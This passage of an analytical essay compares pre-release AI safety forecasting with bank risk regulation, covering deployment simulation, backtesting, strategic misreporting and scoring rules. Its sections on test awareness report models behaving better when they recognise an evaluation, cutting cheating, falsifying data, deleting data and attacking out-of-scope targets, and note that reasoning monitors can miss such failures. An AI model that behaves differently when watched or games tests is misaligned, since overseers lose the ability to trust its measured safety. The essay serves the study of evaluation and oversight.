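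An upper confidence bound would not have prevented the error on calculator hacking. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three cases in roughly 200,000 simulated replies, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 4 per 100,000. The realised rate was nine times higher. The bound allows for sampling error, but this error came mostly from the simulation.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error by running the simulation again after release, this time on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4. If the rate from this second run is called the replay rate, then

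forecast / realised rate = (forecast / replay rate) × (replay rate / realised rate).

The ratio of the forecast to the replay rate measures the effect of using old conversations, because the two runs use the same model and simulated environment and differ only in their conversations. The ratio of the replay rate to the realised rate measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real product. If old conversations double the estimated rate and an unrealistic environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

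The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the real product, and they have since corrected this. Before a release, a developer can check for this kind of fault by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the resulting failure rate with its known rate.

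The change in conversations mattered less than Williams and colleagues had expected. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same product, and they warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model is the first that can manage a user's bank account, conversations with earlier models will contain few requests to move money.

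Outsiders can't normally use a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough estimate from public data, at least for ordinary chat.

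Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so another model has to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this approach on coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They asked a judge model to pick the real session from a pair, and it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the tool simulator more information, such as a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

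OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because outside users have different tasks. Astra's rate of 6.3 per 10,000 also depends on the monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning and could miss failures that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

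### Failures too rare to appear

A simulation can only find failures that occur in the sampled conversations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

The detection limit was higher for new kinds of misbehaviour. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed that the search would find anything that occurred at least ten times. On that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could be 95% confident of finding every one with a rate above about 1 in 35,000. They found no new kinds. Their only evidence that the search works is that it would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model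 in which that behaviour first appeared.

Deployment simulation can therefore test a threshold of 1 in 10,000, but not 1 in 100 million, the rate needed to limit the chance of any failure in a million uses to 1%. Williams and colleagues suggest using the idea of importance sampling to choose conversations. That would help with rare failures in familiar conversations, but not with failures that occur only in response to new kinds of requests.

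### When the model recognises a test

Using real inputs doesn't help if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of this difference. The tester gives the model the same tasks in two kinds of context, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and scores the responses by the same standard. For a harm rate, the Evaluation Differential is

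ED = θ_T − θ,

where θ_T is the failure rate in the test-like contexts and θ the rate in the use-like ones. A negative value means that the model behaves worse in use than in tests.

In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, which appears to satisfy a limit of 10%. Other evidence suggests that test-like contexts suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, so ED is −20 points. The rate in use is then

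θ = θ_T − ED = 5% + 20% = 25%,

two and a half times the limit. The 20 points are an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement. For rarer failures, a much smaller gap is enough. If a model fails in 1 in 10,000 tests, a gap of −0.05 percentage points makes its rate in use six times as high.

Vishwarupe and colleagues use two imaginary models to prove that an average score can't reveal the gap. One model fails in every test-like context and in no use-like context, while the other fails half of the time in both. If half of the runs are in each kind of context, both models fail 50% of the time on average, but ED is 100 points for the first and zero for the second. A model that failed only in use would have the same average. An ordinary benchmark reveals even less, because every run is test-like, so the average is simply θ_T and more runs would only measure it more precisely.

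The remedy, measuring the two contexts separately, is hard to apply when failures are rare. To show that the Evaluation Differential (ED) is no worse than 1 in 10,000, testers would need tens of thousands of runs in contexts that the model can't distinguish from use. But those runs would estimate θ directly, so the ordinary tests wouldn't need correcting. The ED is therefore more useful for warning that a test result can't be trusted than for correcting it.

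### How often models recognise tests

Models are very good at identifying traditional tests when asked. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, according to OpenAI. This is the best evidence that replaying real conversations keeps a model from recognising a test, at least for ordinary chat with that model.

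A model that can identify a test when asked may not process it as a test while working. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for test awareness even when the model's output doesn't mention it. Researchers train one copy of the model to describe another copy's internal activity in words and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description, rewarding descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions showed signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, 16% of the time in a test for destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations.

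Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes contain invented details. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who cite the same figures, add that nobody measured how the model's behaviour changed in these cases. They therefore classify the Evaluation Differential on SWE-bench Verified as undetermined, and treat the test for destructive actions as one where the model might behave worse in deployment.

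Later models seem to recognise tests more often. In the simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed test awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. This suggests the simulation was less convincing to Astra than earlier ones were to GPT-5.2. Even when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

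The same system card reports tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on θ_T at only about 0.26%. But across Apollo's tests, references to being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

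### Whether recognition changes behaviour

How often a model recognises tests doesn't determine how much its behaviour changes, or in which direction. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activity. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

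The best way to find out whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour is to vary that awareness and measure the effect. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about tests increased its covert misbehaviour, and introducing such reasoning reduced it. This is causal evidence that awareness was making the model look safer, but it doesn't give the failure rate in deployment, which differs from a test in many other ways.

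*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment that comes closer to measuring the gap. It tested two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

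Both versions were artificial, but if the one without the sentence is treated as real use, the ED is −27 points for Fable 5.2 and −4 for Fable 5.1. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for rare failures, but if it did, a model that failed in 1 in 10,000 tests would fail in about 1 in 2,000 uses.

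cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that 43% of the transcripts in an automated audit scored 6 or higher out of 10 for test awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 or more means that a judge model connected the awareness to a concrete choice by the model being tested. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made Mythos 5.2 look better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell how to adjust a measured failure rate for test awareness.

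Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment with apparent internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behavior. The tests overstate the danger in deployment if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, but real systems are also at risk if it sometimes reaches that conclusion by mistake.

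### The difference from market risk

A bank's risk model also depends on an assumption about how its data relate to the future, and a year of calm trading may be a poor guide to a crisis. But the historical prices in the model come from real trading, not a test set up for the supervisor, and share prices don't become calmer because a bank is calculating its VaR.

The bank's portfolio does change in response to how its risk is measured, as with the naked options in the earlier example, and prices can change too if many banks trade under the same limit. But these are people's reactions to a rule, and a supervisor can study their incentives and inspect their positions. When an AI model recognises a test, the model itself reacts to being measured, and its developers may not know that it has done so.

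Supervisors can also backtest a bank's VaR every trading day. The closest AI equivalent is Williams and colleagues' comparison of forecast and realised rates after release, but it happens only once per model. The 700,000 conversations provide an accurate measure of GPT-5.4's rates, at least as the grader defined them. They are much weaker evidence of how well the method will forecast the next release, because one fault in the simulated environment can distort the forecasts for many of the 20 categories at once. The comparison also relies on the same grader before and after release, so a failure that the grader can't recognise would be missing from both the forecast and the realised rate.

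## When the firm supplies the estimate: optimistic models and penalties for being wrong

Supervisors let banks use their own risk models because a bank knows its portfolio better than outsiders do. An AI developer likewise knows its model better than a regulator does. But a firm that profits from a low risk estimate has an incentive to produce one.

### Honest error and strategic choice

A firm can report a very wrong estimate in good faith. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs suffered several losses in a row that, according to its models, should occur once in 10¹³⁵ years. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, cites this case and distinguishes two explanations for such errors. The firm may have made an honest mistake, since there is little data on extreme losses. Or it may have known of a better model and reported the one that let it hold less capital.

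The remedy depends on why the firm's estimate is too optimistic. A regulator can deal with honest mistakes by adding a safety margin or asking for better statistics. Neither helps much if the firm is withholding a better estimate, in which case the regulator has to make honesty more profitable.

Colliard suggests a way to tell honest errors in a bank's risk estimates from strategic ones. The size of an honest error shouldn't depend on how much the bank gains from it, whereas strategic estimates should become more optimistic when the bank is short of capital, when demand for its loans is high, or when a lower risk estimate saves it more capital.

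### How a penalty can make the report honest

In Colliard's model, which *Management Science* later published, the bank knows which risk model is right and the regulator sees only the model that the bank reports. A more optimistic report allows more lending. With $4 million of its own funds, a bank can lend $50 million under a capital requirement of 8% and $100 million under one of 4%. The bank wants to lend more than is good for society, because a deposit insurer bears part of the losses if it fails. The two parties then move in this order:

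1. The regulator announces a capital requirement for each possible risk model, and a penalty for each combination of reported model and later losses.
2. The bank learns which model is right and reports one. Reporting too optimistic a model has a cost, such as the work of persuading the supervisor to accept it.
3. The bank lends as much as the requirement allows.
4. Some borrowers default, and the bank pays whatever penalty applies.

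The penalty is heavy when the losses were improbable under the reported model. Suppose a safe bank has a 95% chance of low losses and a risky bank has an 80% chance. Each can leave the scheme and use the standardised method, which would earn the safe bank $10 million and the risky bank $9 million. The regulator sets the penalties so that a bank reporting the safe model keeps $10.53 million if losses are low and nothing if they are high. A bank reporting the risky model keeps $9 million either way.

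The safe bank expects 95% of $10.53 million, or about $10 million, so it stays in the scheme. If the risky bank pretends to be safe, it expects 80% of $10.53 million, or about $8.4 million. That is less than the $9 million it gets for telling the truth, so the regulator learns the right model without knowing it beforehand.

In general, if p₁ and p₂ are the safe and risky banks' chances of low losses, v₁ and v₂ are what they could earn outside the scheme, and c is the cost of misreporting, the risky bank reports honestly when

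c ≥ v₁ × p₂/p₁ − v₂.

If the risky bank's chance of low losses were 90% instead of 80%, pretending to be safe would bring it $9.47 million. It would then lie unless misreporting cost it at least $0.47 million. The penalty works best when the two models differ widely in their predictions about losses that the regulator will see.

For the penalty to work, the regulator still has to know which models are possible and what each one predicts, and the bank has to know which one is right. The penalty therefore can't get a better estimate from a bank that sincerely believes a wrong model.

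### The traffic-light backtest

Basel's backtest for trading risk is a penalty of this kind. Supervisors count exceptions, the days when a bank loses more than its VaR, over about 250 trading days. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes the three zones of the 1996 Basel rules, under which a bank's capital multiplier rises from 3 to as much as 4 as exceptions increase. The last column of the table shows the odds for a bank that understates its VaR by 20%, if its losses follow a normal distribution. That bank should expect 7.8 exceptions a year, compared with 2.5 for a bank whose VaR is correct.

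| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier | Probability if VaR is correct | Probability if VaR is 20% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89% | 11% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 10% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 13% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 14% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | Under 0.1% | 26% |

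A year of trading therefore exposes most banks that understate their risk this much, but the surcharge is mild. The bank in the earlier example, with a steady VaR of $20 million, has to hold $60 million of capital. If it reports $16 million, it holds $48 million. If it then has eight exceptions, its multiplier rises to 3.75 and its requirement to $60 million, which an honest bank would have held all along. Even in the red zone it would hold only $64 million.

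The bank also holds less capital now and faces the surcharge later, perhaps when raising money is easier. The scrutiny that comes with the surcharge probably deters banks more. In the yellow zone, the bank must prove that its model is sound, and in the red zone, the supervisor can withdraw permission to use it.

Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, studied 19 banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2016 and found that the penalties gave them only weak incentives to improve their models. Banks with more past exceptions were slightly more likely to report switching to a model that required more capital, but the new models performed worse afterwards. Sizova also criticises the newer Basel standard for halving the surcharges, but the standard halves the basic multiplier too, from 3 to 1.5, so the penalty is the same in proportion to the requirement.

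### Evidence from trading desks

Begley and colleagues used exceptions to test whether banks understate their risk when capital is scarce. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, so it should have an exception on one day in 100 however much risk it takes. If exceptions become more frequent when a bank is short of capital, its reported VaR has probably become too low.

The main sample covers 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013, with 497 quarterly observations. A correct model would give about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54 overall. But they averaged 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. In calm years the banks were, if anything, too cautious, perhaps because they wanted to stay well inside the green zone.

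Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and removed the effect of shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity ratio was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. They estimate, under some simplifying assumptions, that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when supervisors most needed reliable estimates, the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

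The banks may still have been honest, since those least prepared for the crisis may have lost capital and had bad models at the same time. To address this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four or more exceptions over the last three quarters expects to end up in the yellow zone anyway, so it has less to lose from another one. Banks with four to seven past exceptions averaged 2.48 in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for banks with two or three.

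The comparison assumes that the quality of risk models doesn't jump at the same boundary. This is plausible, but a bank with a bad model will tend to have many exceptions before and after, and only 24 observations were in the yellow group. The link between low capital and later exceptions is stronger evidence of strategic choice, especially since it was larger for banks that did more trading and so had more capital to save.

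### Evidence from loans

Supervisors can't backtest default estimates for loans as easily, because each estimate usually covers a year and yields few observations. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) found another basis for comparison in Germany, where large banks moved their loan portfolios to internal models one at a time from 2007.

Two of these banks might have lent to the same firm. One holds its loan in a portfolio where its estimate of the firm's probability of default determines the capital requirement, while the other holds its loan in a portfolio still awaiting approval, where the estimate has no effect on capital. Behn and colleagues found that banks reported lower probabilities of default when the estimate affected capital requirements. Across the portfolios on internal models, the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual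 default rates.

The banks also charged higher interest on the loans for which they reported lower risk. This suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they told the supervisor, although a bank with little competition can also charge more. Behn and colleagues therefore checked whether the bias was larger where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital, and it was. *The limits of model-based regulation*, the version published in 2022, also reports that banks that gained more from underreporting did more of it.

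Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared banks that had lent to the same borrower through a syndicate, a group of lenders that share one loan. They found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. Across a whole portfolio, estimates of the probability of default differed by up to one percentage point. According to slides on the study, this bias could reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets, on which its capital requirement depends, by up to 20%. Banks with little capital also charged interest rates that were less consistent with their own risk estimates.

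Disagreement between banks is not enough to show bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, looked at loans that more than one of nine large US banks had rated. The banks' default probabilities differed substantially, but honest analysts could easily disagree that much, and only a few banks were systematically above or below the median. However, many banks differed systematically in how much they expected to lose after a default, which significantly affected their capital requirements. In the other studies, the errors grow with the gain from making them, which suggests that they are strategic.

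### When the bank that owes the penalty has failed

Colliard's penalty has a weakness that the traffic-light backtest mostly avoids. Suppose two risk models assign the same probability to every share of defaults below 10% and differ only in the probabilities they assign to larger shares. The regulator can then learn which model was right only if the share of defaults reaches 10% or more.

A bank that reports the optimistic model may have failed by the time its losses show that the report was too optimistic. If it has $4 million of its own funds, lends $100 million at 5% interest and pays no interest on its $96 million of deposits, it fails once more than 8.6% of its loans default, and it then has nothing left to pay a penalty. Colliard proves that in this situation the regulator must bail out some banks if it is to get honest reports, keep the ideal capital requirements and avoid overpaying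 the banks.

The bail-out goes to banks that reported high risk and then failed. Their shareholders keep something, while those of a failed bank that had reported low risk get nothing. This makes a pessimistic report more attractive, but a government may have good reasons not to promise money to failed banks. Without bail-outs, Colliard finds two imperfect solutions:

- The regulator can raise the requirement for banks that report the optimistic model until they would survive long enough to pay. In the example, this takes a requirement of 5.5% instead of 4%, which cuts lending from $100 million to about $73 million if the interest rate stays the same.
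- The regulator can leave risky banks with more profit when they report honestly, so that they have no reason to pretend.

The first solution is cheaper when few banks are truly safe, or when a small rise in the requirement is enough to keep banks solvent. The second is cheaper when risky banks are rare or when misreporting is already costly.

If the regulator can't use penalties at all, it can make the capital requirement depend less on the bank's report. With requirements of 5% and 7% instead of 4% and 8%, a risky bank gains less by pretending to be safe. But the safe bank then lends less than it should, and the risky bank lends more than it should.

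A flat limit on leverage requires the same minimum of capital, say 5%, whatever model a bank reports. For a single bank, it never makes misreporting worse, although it restricts the safest banks too much. But it can encourage misreporting when several banks compete to lend to the same borrowers. The limit forces the safest banks to lend less, so the interest rate on loans rises. Riskier banks, which already hold more than the minimum, then earn more on each extra loan and have more reason to report an optimistic model. In one of Colliard's simulations, a 5% limit raises the interest rate from 8.5% to 8.8% and makes some risky banks riskier, though safe banks become safer.

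Colliard ranks the leverage limit below all the other options, but only for strategic misreporting. If banks' estimates are unreliable even when reported honestly, a limit that doesn't depend on them is much easier to defend. The German and American evidence suggests that both problems exist, so a regulator probably can't choose a remedy for one and ignore the other.

### Backtesting an AI developer's estimate

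The banks' method works fairly well for common AI failures. Suppose a developer claims a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. After release, reviewers grade a random sample of 100,000 uses, and the regulator fines the developer if they find more than four unacceptable actions. The developer has a 97% chance of being fined, compared with 0.4% if its claim were true. OpenAI's comparison of forecast and realised rates is already a backtest of this kind, but it carries no fine.

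Now suppose the developer claims a failure rate of 1 in 100 million uses, low enough to keep the chance of any failure in a million uses to 1%, but the true rate is 1 in 10 million. The chance of seeing no failure in a million uses is 99% if the claim is true and 90% at the actual rate, so a clean record is hardly evidence for the claim. The first failure would be strong evidence against it, but that failure would itself be the disaster.

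The fine would also have to be much larger. The table assumes that the false claim is worth $100 million to the developer and the fine is just large enough to remove that gain.

| | Common failure | Catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| True rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Uses checked | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fine applies after | More than 4 failures | Any failure |
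| Chance that a false claim leads to a fine | 97% | 9.5% |
| Smallest fine that removes the gain | $103 million | $1.05 billion |
| Expected fine if the claim is true | $0.4 million | $10 million |

The billion-dollar fine falls due just after a catastrophe, when victims' claims may already have bankrupted the developer. This is Colliard's problem of the failed bank, and it may be worse for AI. A bank's exceptions usually come in small numbers while the bank is healthy, but the first exception to a one-in-100-million claim may be the catastrophe itself.

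A very popular model would produce the data sooner. Over a billion uses, we would expect about 10 failures if the firm's claim is true and about 100 if it is exaggerated, a difference that is easy to detect. But if each failure is a catastrophe, no regulator would wait for enough of them to check the claim.

Some of Colliard's other remedies have counterparts in AI. The regulator could limit the number of users until the developer is rich enough to pay for a first failure. It could also give no credit for claimed failure probabilities below a set limit, as the British nuclear guidelines did for software. A developer would then gain nothing by claiming 1 in 100 million.

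Such a ceiling works like the leverage limit, however, and could backfire in the same way. If it keeps the safest AI models from serving as many people as they could, overstating the safety of a riskier model becomes more profitable because there are unserved customers to win. Whether this would happen depends on how easily customers switch between AI models, which we can't learn from Colliard's model of bank loans.

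### Choosing the luckiest candidate

A firm can also reach an optimistic estimate without lying. Developers usually produce many versions of a model before release, with different training runs, instructions and safety filters, and choose among them partly by test results.

Suppose that the rule requires 1,000 tests without a failure, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound at 0.3%. A model with a harm rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing:

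0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ = 5.0%.

If the developer has 20 candidates with this harm rate, and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0496)²⁰ = 64%.

The developer releases the candidate that passed and truthfully reports 1,000 clean tests, though that candidate is no safer than the other 19. A developer with only one model can get the same result by applying a fix that does nothing after each failure and restarting the tests. The model would pass after about 20 attempts on average.

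Banks face a similar temptation when they choose what to buy. In *Any Regulation of Risk Increases Risk*, Maymin and Maymin (2012) imagine 1,000 securities with identical true risk, each measured from 60 months of returns. By chance, about 1% of them will look at least 20% safer than they are. A rule that sets capital by measured risk requires the least capital for these securities, so banks will tend to buy them, and to buy the same ones as each other. Maymin and Maymin conclude that any objective rule increases risk. This goes too far, because a regulator can correct for luck, for instance by moving extreme measurements towards the average. But their example shows why the lowest estimate in a large group is usually too low.

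The simplest correction for AI is to test the chosen candidate again on 1,000 new prompts. This lowers the probability that the developer can release a model with a 0.3% harm rate from 64% to about 3%. Alternatively, the regulator could require about 2,000 clean tests of each candidate, so that the chance of any of the 20 passing stays at 5%. The regulator would need to know how many candidates there were, so developers would have to register them before testing.

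The rejected candidates' results are useful too. A regulator who saw all 20 sets of results would find about 60 failures in 20,000 tests, a rate of 0.3%. If the candidates share most of their training, this rate is much better evidence about the released model than its own clean record. If they are very similar and face the same prompts, their results will not be independent. The probability that at least one passes will then be below 64%, but each hidden failure will be stronger evidence about the model that passed.

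### Scoring rules for rare events

A regulator could score every estimate a firm submits, rather than fining the firm only when an estimate looks bad. A scoring rule sets a penalty based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they really believe.

One proper rule charges −ln p when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't, where p is the forecast. If the true rate is q, the extra penalty that a wrong forecast incurs, on average per use, is approximately

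q × ln(q/p) − q + p.

A developer that reports a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is 1 in 10,000 can expect an extra penalty of about 140 over a million uses. If it reports 1 in 100 million when the true rate is 1 in 10 million, the extra penalty is about 0.14. Both reports understate the rate tenfold, but the incentive to avoid doing so is 1,000 times weaker for the rarer failure. A regulator could multiply the penalties by 1,000, but the developer would then owe most of the money after a failure it might not survive.

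This rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite. Its penalty for estimating p when the true probability is q is

∫ (t − q) / (t + h)ᵃ dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant h keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and a sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. If h is negligible and a is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives the same penalty as one ten times too high. If a is 2, the penalty for the low estimate is 4.8 times as large.

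Parulekar and Liu used the score to compare estimation methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. In each case, the event was the model ranking a certain token as the most likely to come next, given random input. They chose events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Earlier researchers had measured these probabilities with 4.3 billion samples per type of input. Even with that many samples, an event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times, so the measurement has a standard error of 48%.

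The best method depended on a. With a at 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's new method was the most accurate on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With a at 2, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety regulator would probably prefer the second setting, since missing a real danger is usually worse than a false alarm. The choice is a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and the regulator should make it before developers submit their methods.

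Paying developers according to this score would be riskier than using it to compare methods. Parulekar and Liu multiply each penalty by q to the power a − 2, so that errors at different probabilities are treated equally. This works when q is known, as in their experiments. But suppose a developer considers rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million equally likely, so its predictive probability is about 1 in 20,000. With a at 1.5, the extra factor gives the lower rate 100 times the weight of the higher one. The developer then minimises its expected penalty by reporting about 1 in a million, which is 50 times too low. With a at 2, the factor is always one and the best report is about 1 in 20,000.

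A regulator could still use such a score to check a developer's method on failures that are common enough to count, and reject estimates from methods that do badly. That would make it harder for developers to pick a method because it gives favourable answers. But a good score wouldn't show that the method also works for a catastrophic failure that nobody has observed. Parulekar and Liu haven't tested their approach on large models or realistic prompts, and they describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

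## When the regulator believes something different: conditions for its belief to bind

Penalties and scoring rules can discourage a firm from hiding its best estimate, but they don't help when the firm reports its belief honestly and the regulator disagrees. Suppose both are sincere, but the firm judges the model or portfolio by F, the regulator judges it by R, and neither can persuade the other. The regulator can still make R binding by calculating the limit with R and holding the firm to it.

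### A limit calculated with the regulator's belief

Bäuerle and Chen work out how an investment firm behaves under such a limit. The setting is the same as Basak and Shapiro's, except that the firm has only a prior over a list of possible market prices of risk. The regulator gives the values on this list different probabilities. The firm chooses its final wealth W to

maximise E_F[U(W)], subject to P_R(W ≥ m) ≥ 1 − α and E_F[ξW] ≤ w₀.

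The subscripts show whose belief enters each calculation. U is the firm's utility and m is the floor. The last condition keeps the firm within its starting wealth w₀. The regulator's belief appears only in the requirement to reach the floor.

Their Theorem 4.1 shows that the three regions of Basak and Shapiro's solution survive. What changes is ξ₂, the boundary beyond which the firm leaves states uninsured. If R and F agree, ξ₂ is a fixed number. If they differ, it depends on the ratio

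η = (probability of the state under R) / (probability of the state under F),

which varies with the course of share prices, so the boundary varies too.

The reason is easiest to see one state at a time. Let y be the floor divided by the wealth that the firm would otherwise have in that state. With logarithmic utility, the firm tops its wealth up to the floor if

y − 1 − ln y ≤ λη,

where λ is zero when the limit doesn't bind and grows as the limit becomes harder to meet. The left side is what topping up costs the firm, and it rises with the size of the gap. Suppose λ is 0.1. In a state that both parties consider equally likely, the firm tops up if it would otherwise have at least 66% of the floor. In a state that the regulator considers twice as likely as the firm does, it tops up from as low as 56%. In a state that the regulator considers half as likely, it tops up only from 74%. The firm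 therefore buys more protection in the states that worry the regulator, even though it still thinks the regulator is wrong about them.

Bäuerle and Chen's numerical examples don't show this effect because they vary a prior that both parties share, but a case with two beliefs is easy to work out from their parameters. The firm starts with $100 million, the floor after ten years is $120 million, the interest rate is 3% and α is 5%. The market price of risk is 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35, and the firm considers these three values equally likely.

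If the firm calculates the limit with its own belief, it leaves the worst 5% of states uninsured. A regulator who gives the three values probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% calculates that the same plan misses the floor 6.6% of the time. To satisfy this regulator, the firm has to insure more states, until the probability of missing the floor is 5% under the regulator's belief, R, which makes it 3.8% under the firm's own belief, F. The firm then acts as though it had accepted a stricter limit, although its belief about shares hasn't changed.

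### When the difference in beliefs matters

A simpler case gives a formula for how much stricter the limit becomes. Suppose both parties think that losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, but the regulator's estimate of volatility (the standard deviation of losses) is v times the firm's. A 1% limit under R puts ℓ at 2.33 of the regulator's standard deviations, or 2.33 × v of the firm's. The firm would therefore put the probability of exceeding ℓ at

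P_F(L > ℓ) = 1 − Φ(2.33 × v),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Regulator's volatility as a multiple of the firm's | The regulator's 1% limit, as the firm sees it |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 1.25 | 0.18% |
| 1.5 | 0.024% |
| 2 | 0.00016% |

With a multiple of 1.5, the firm has to behave as if its own limit were about 1 in 4,100 instead of 1 in 100. But a firm that had been exactly at its own limit could comply by cutting every position by a third. The probability changes so much because the tail of the normal distribution thins out very quickly. If the probability of a loss above x were proportional to 1/x³ instead, the same disagreement about the scale of losses would turn 1% into 0.30%.

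Whether R affects the firm depends on which portfolio the firm wants. Suppose the VaR limit is $20 million and the regulator's volatility estimate is 1.5 times the firm's. If the firm wants a portfolio with a volatility of $5 million by its own estimate, the regulator calculates a VaR of $17.4 million and has no objection. If the firm wants a volatility of $7 million, its own VaR is $16.3 million but the regulator's is $24.4 million. The disagreement changes the portfolio only in the second case. At a volatility of $9 million, the firm would already exceed the limit by its own estimate.

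So R is stricter than F only if, under R, the probability of a large loss exceeds α for the action the firm would choose under its own estimate. General pessimism is not enough. A regulator who considers shares very dangerous and bonds safe won't restrict a firm that wants to hold bonds. Similarly, a regulator who fears that a model could help people make nerve agents won't restrict a developer that has already decided to block every detailed question about them.

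A limit can also be too strict for anyone to meet. Chen, Laudagé and Zhu (2026), in *Optimal collective investment under regulatory uncertainty*, calculate how likely a firm is to meet the requirement without regulation, and the highest probability of meeting it that any plan could achieve with the firm's money. A rule that requires no more than the first probability doesn't bind, and a rule that requires more than the second is impossible to satisfy. In their model, the parties are uncertain about which floor will apply and not about the probabilities, but a regulator could calculate both levels under R in the same way.

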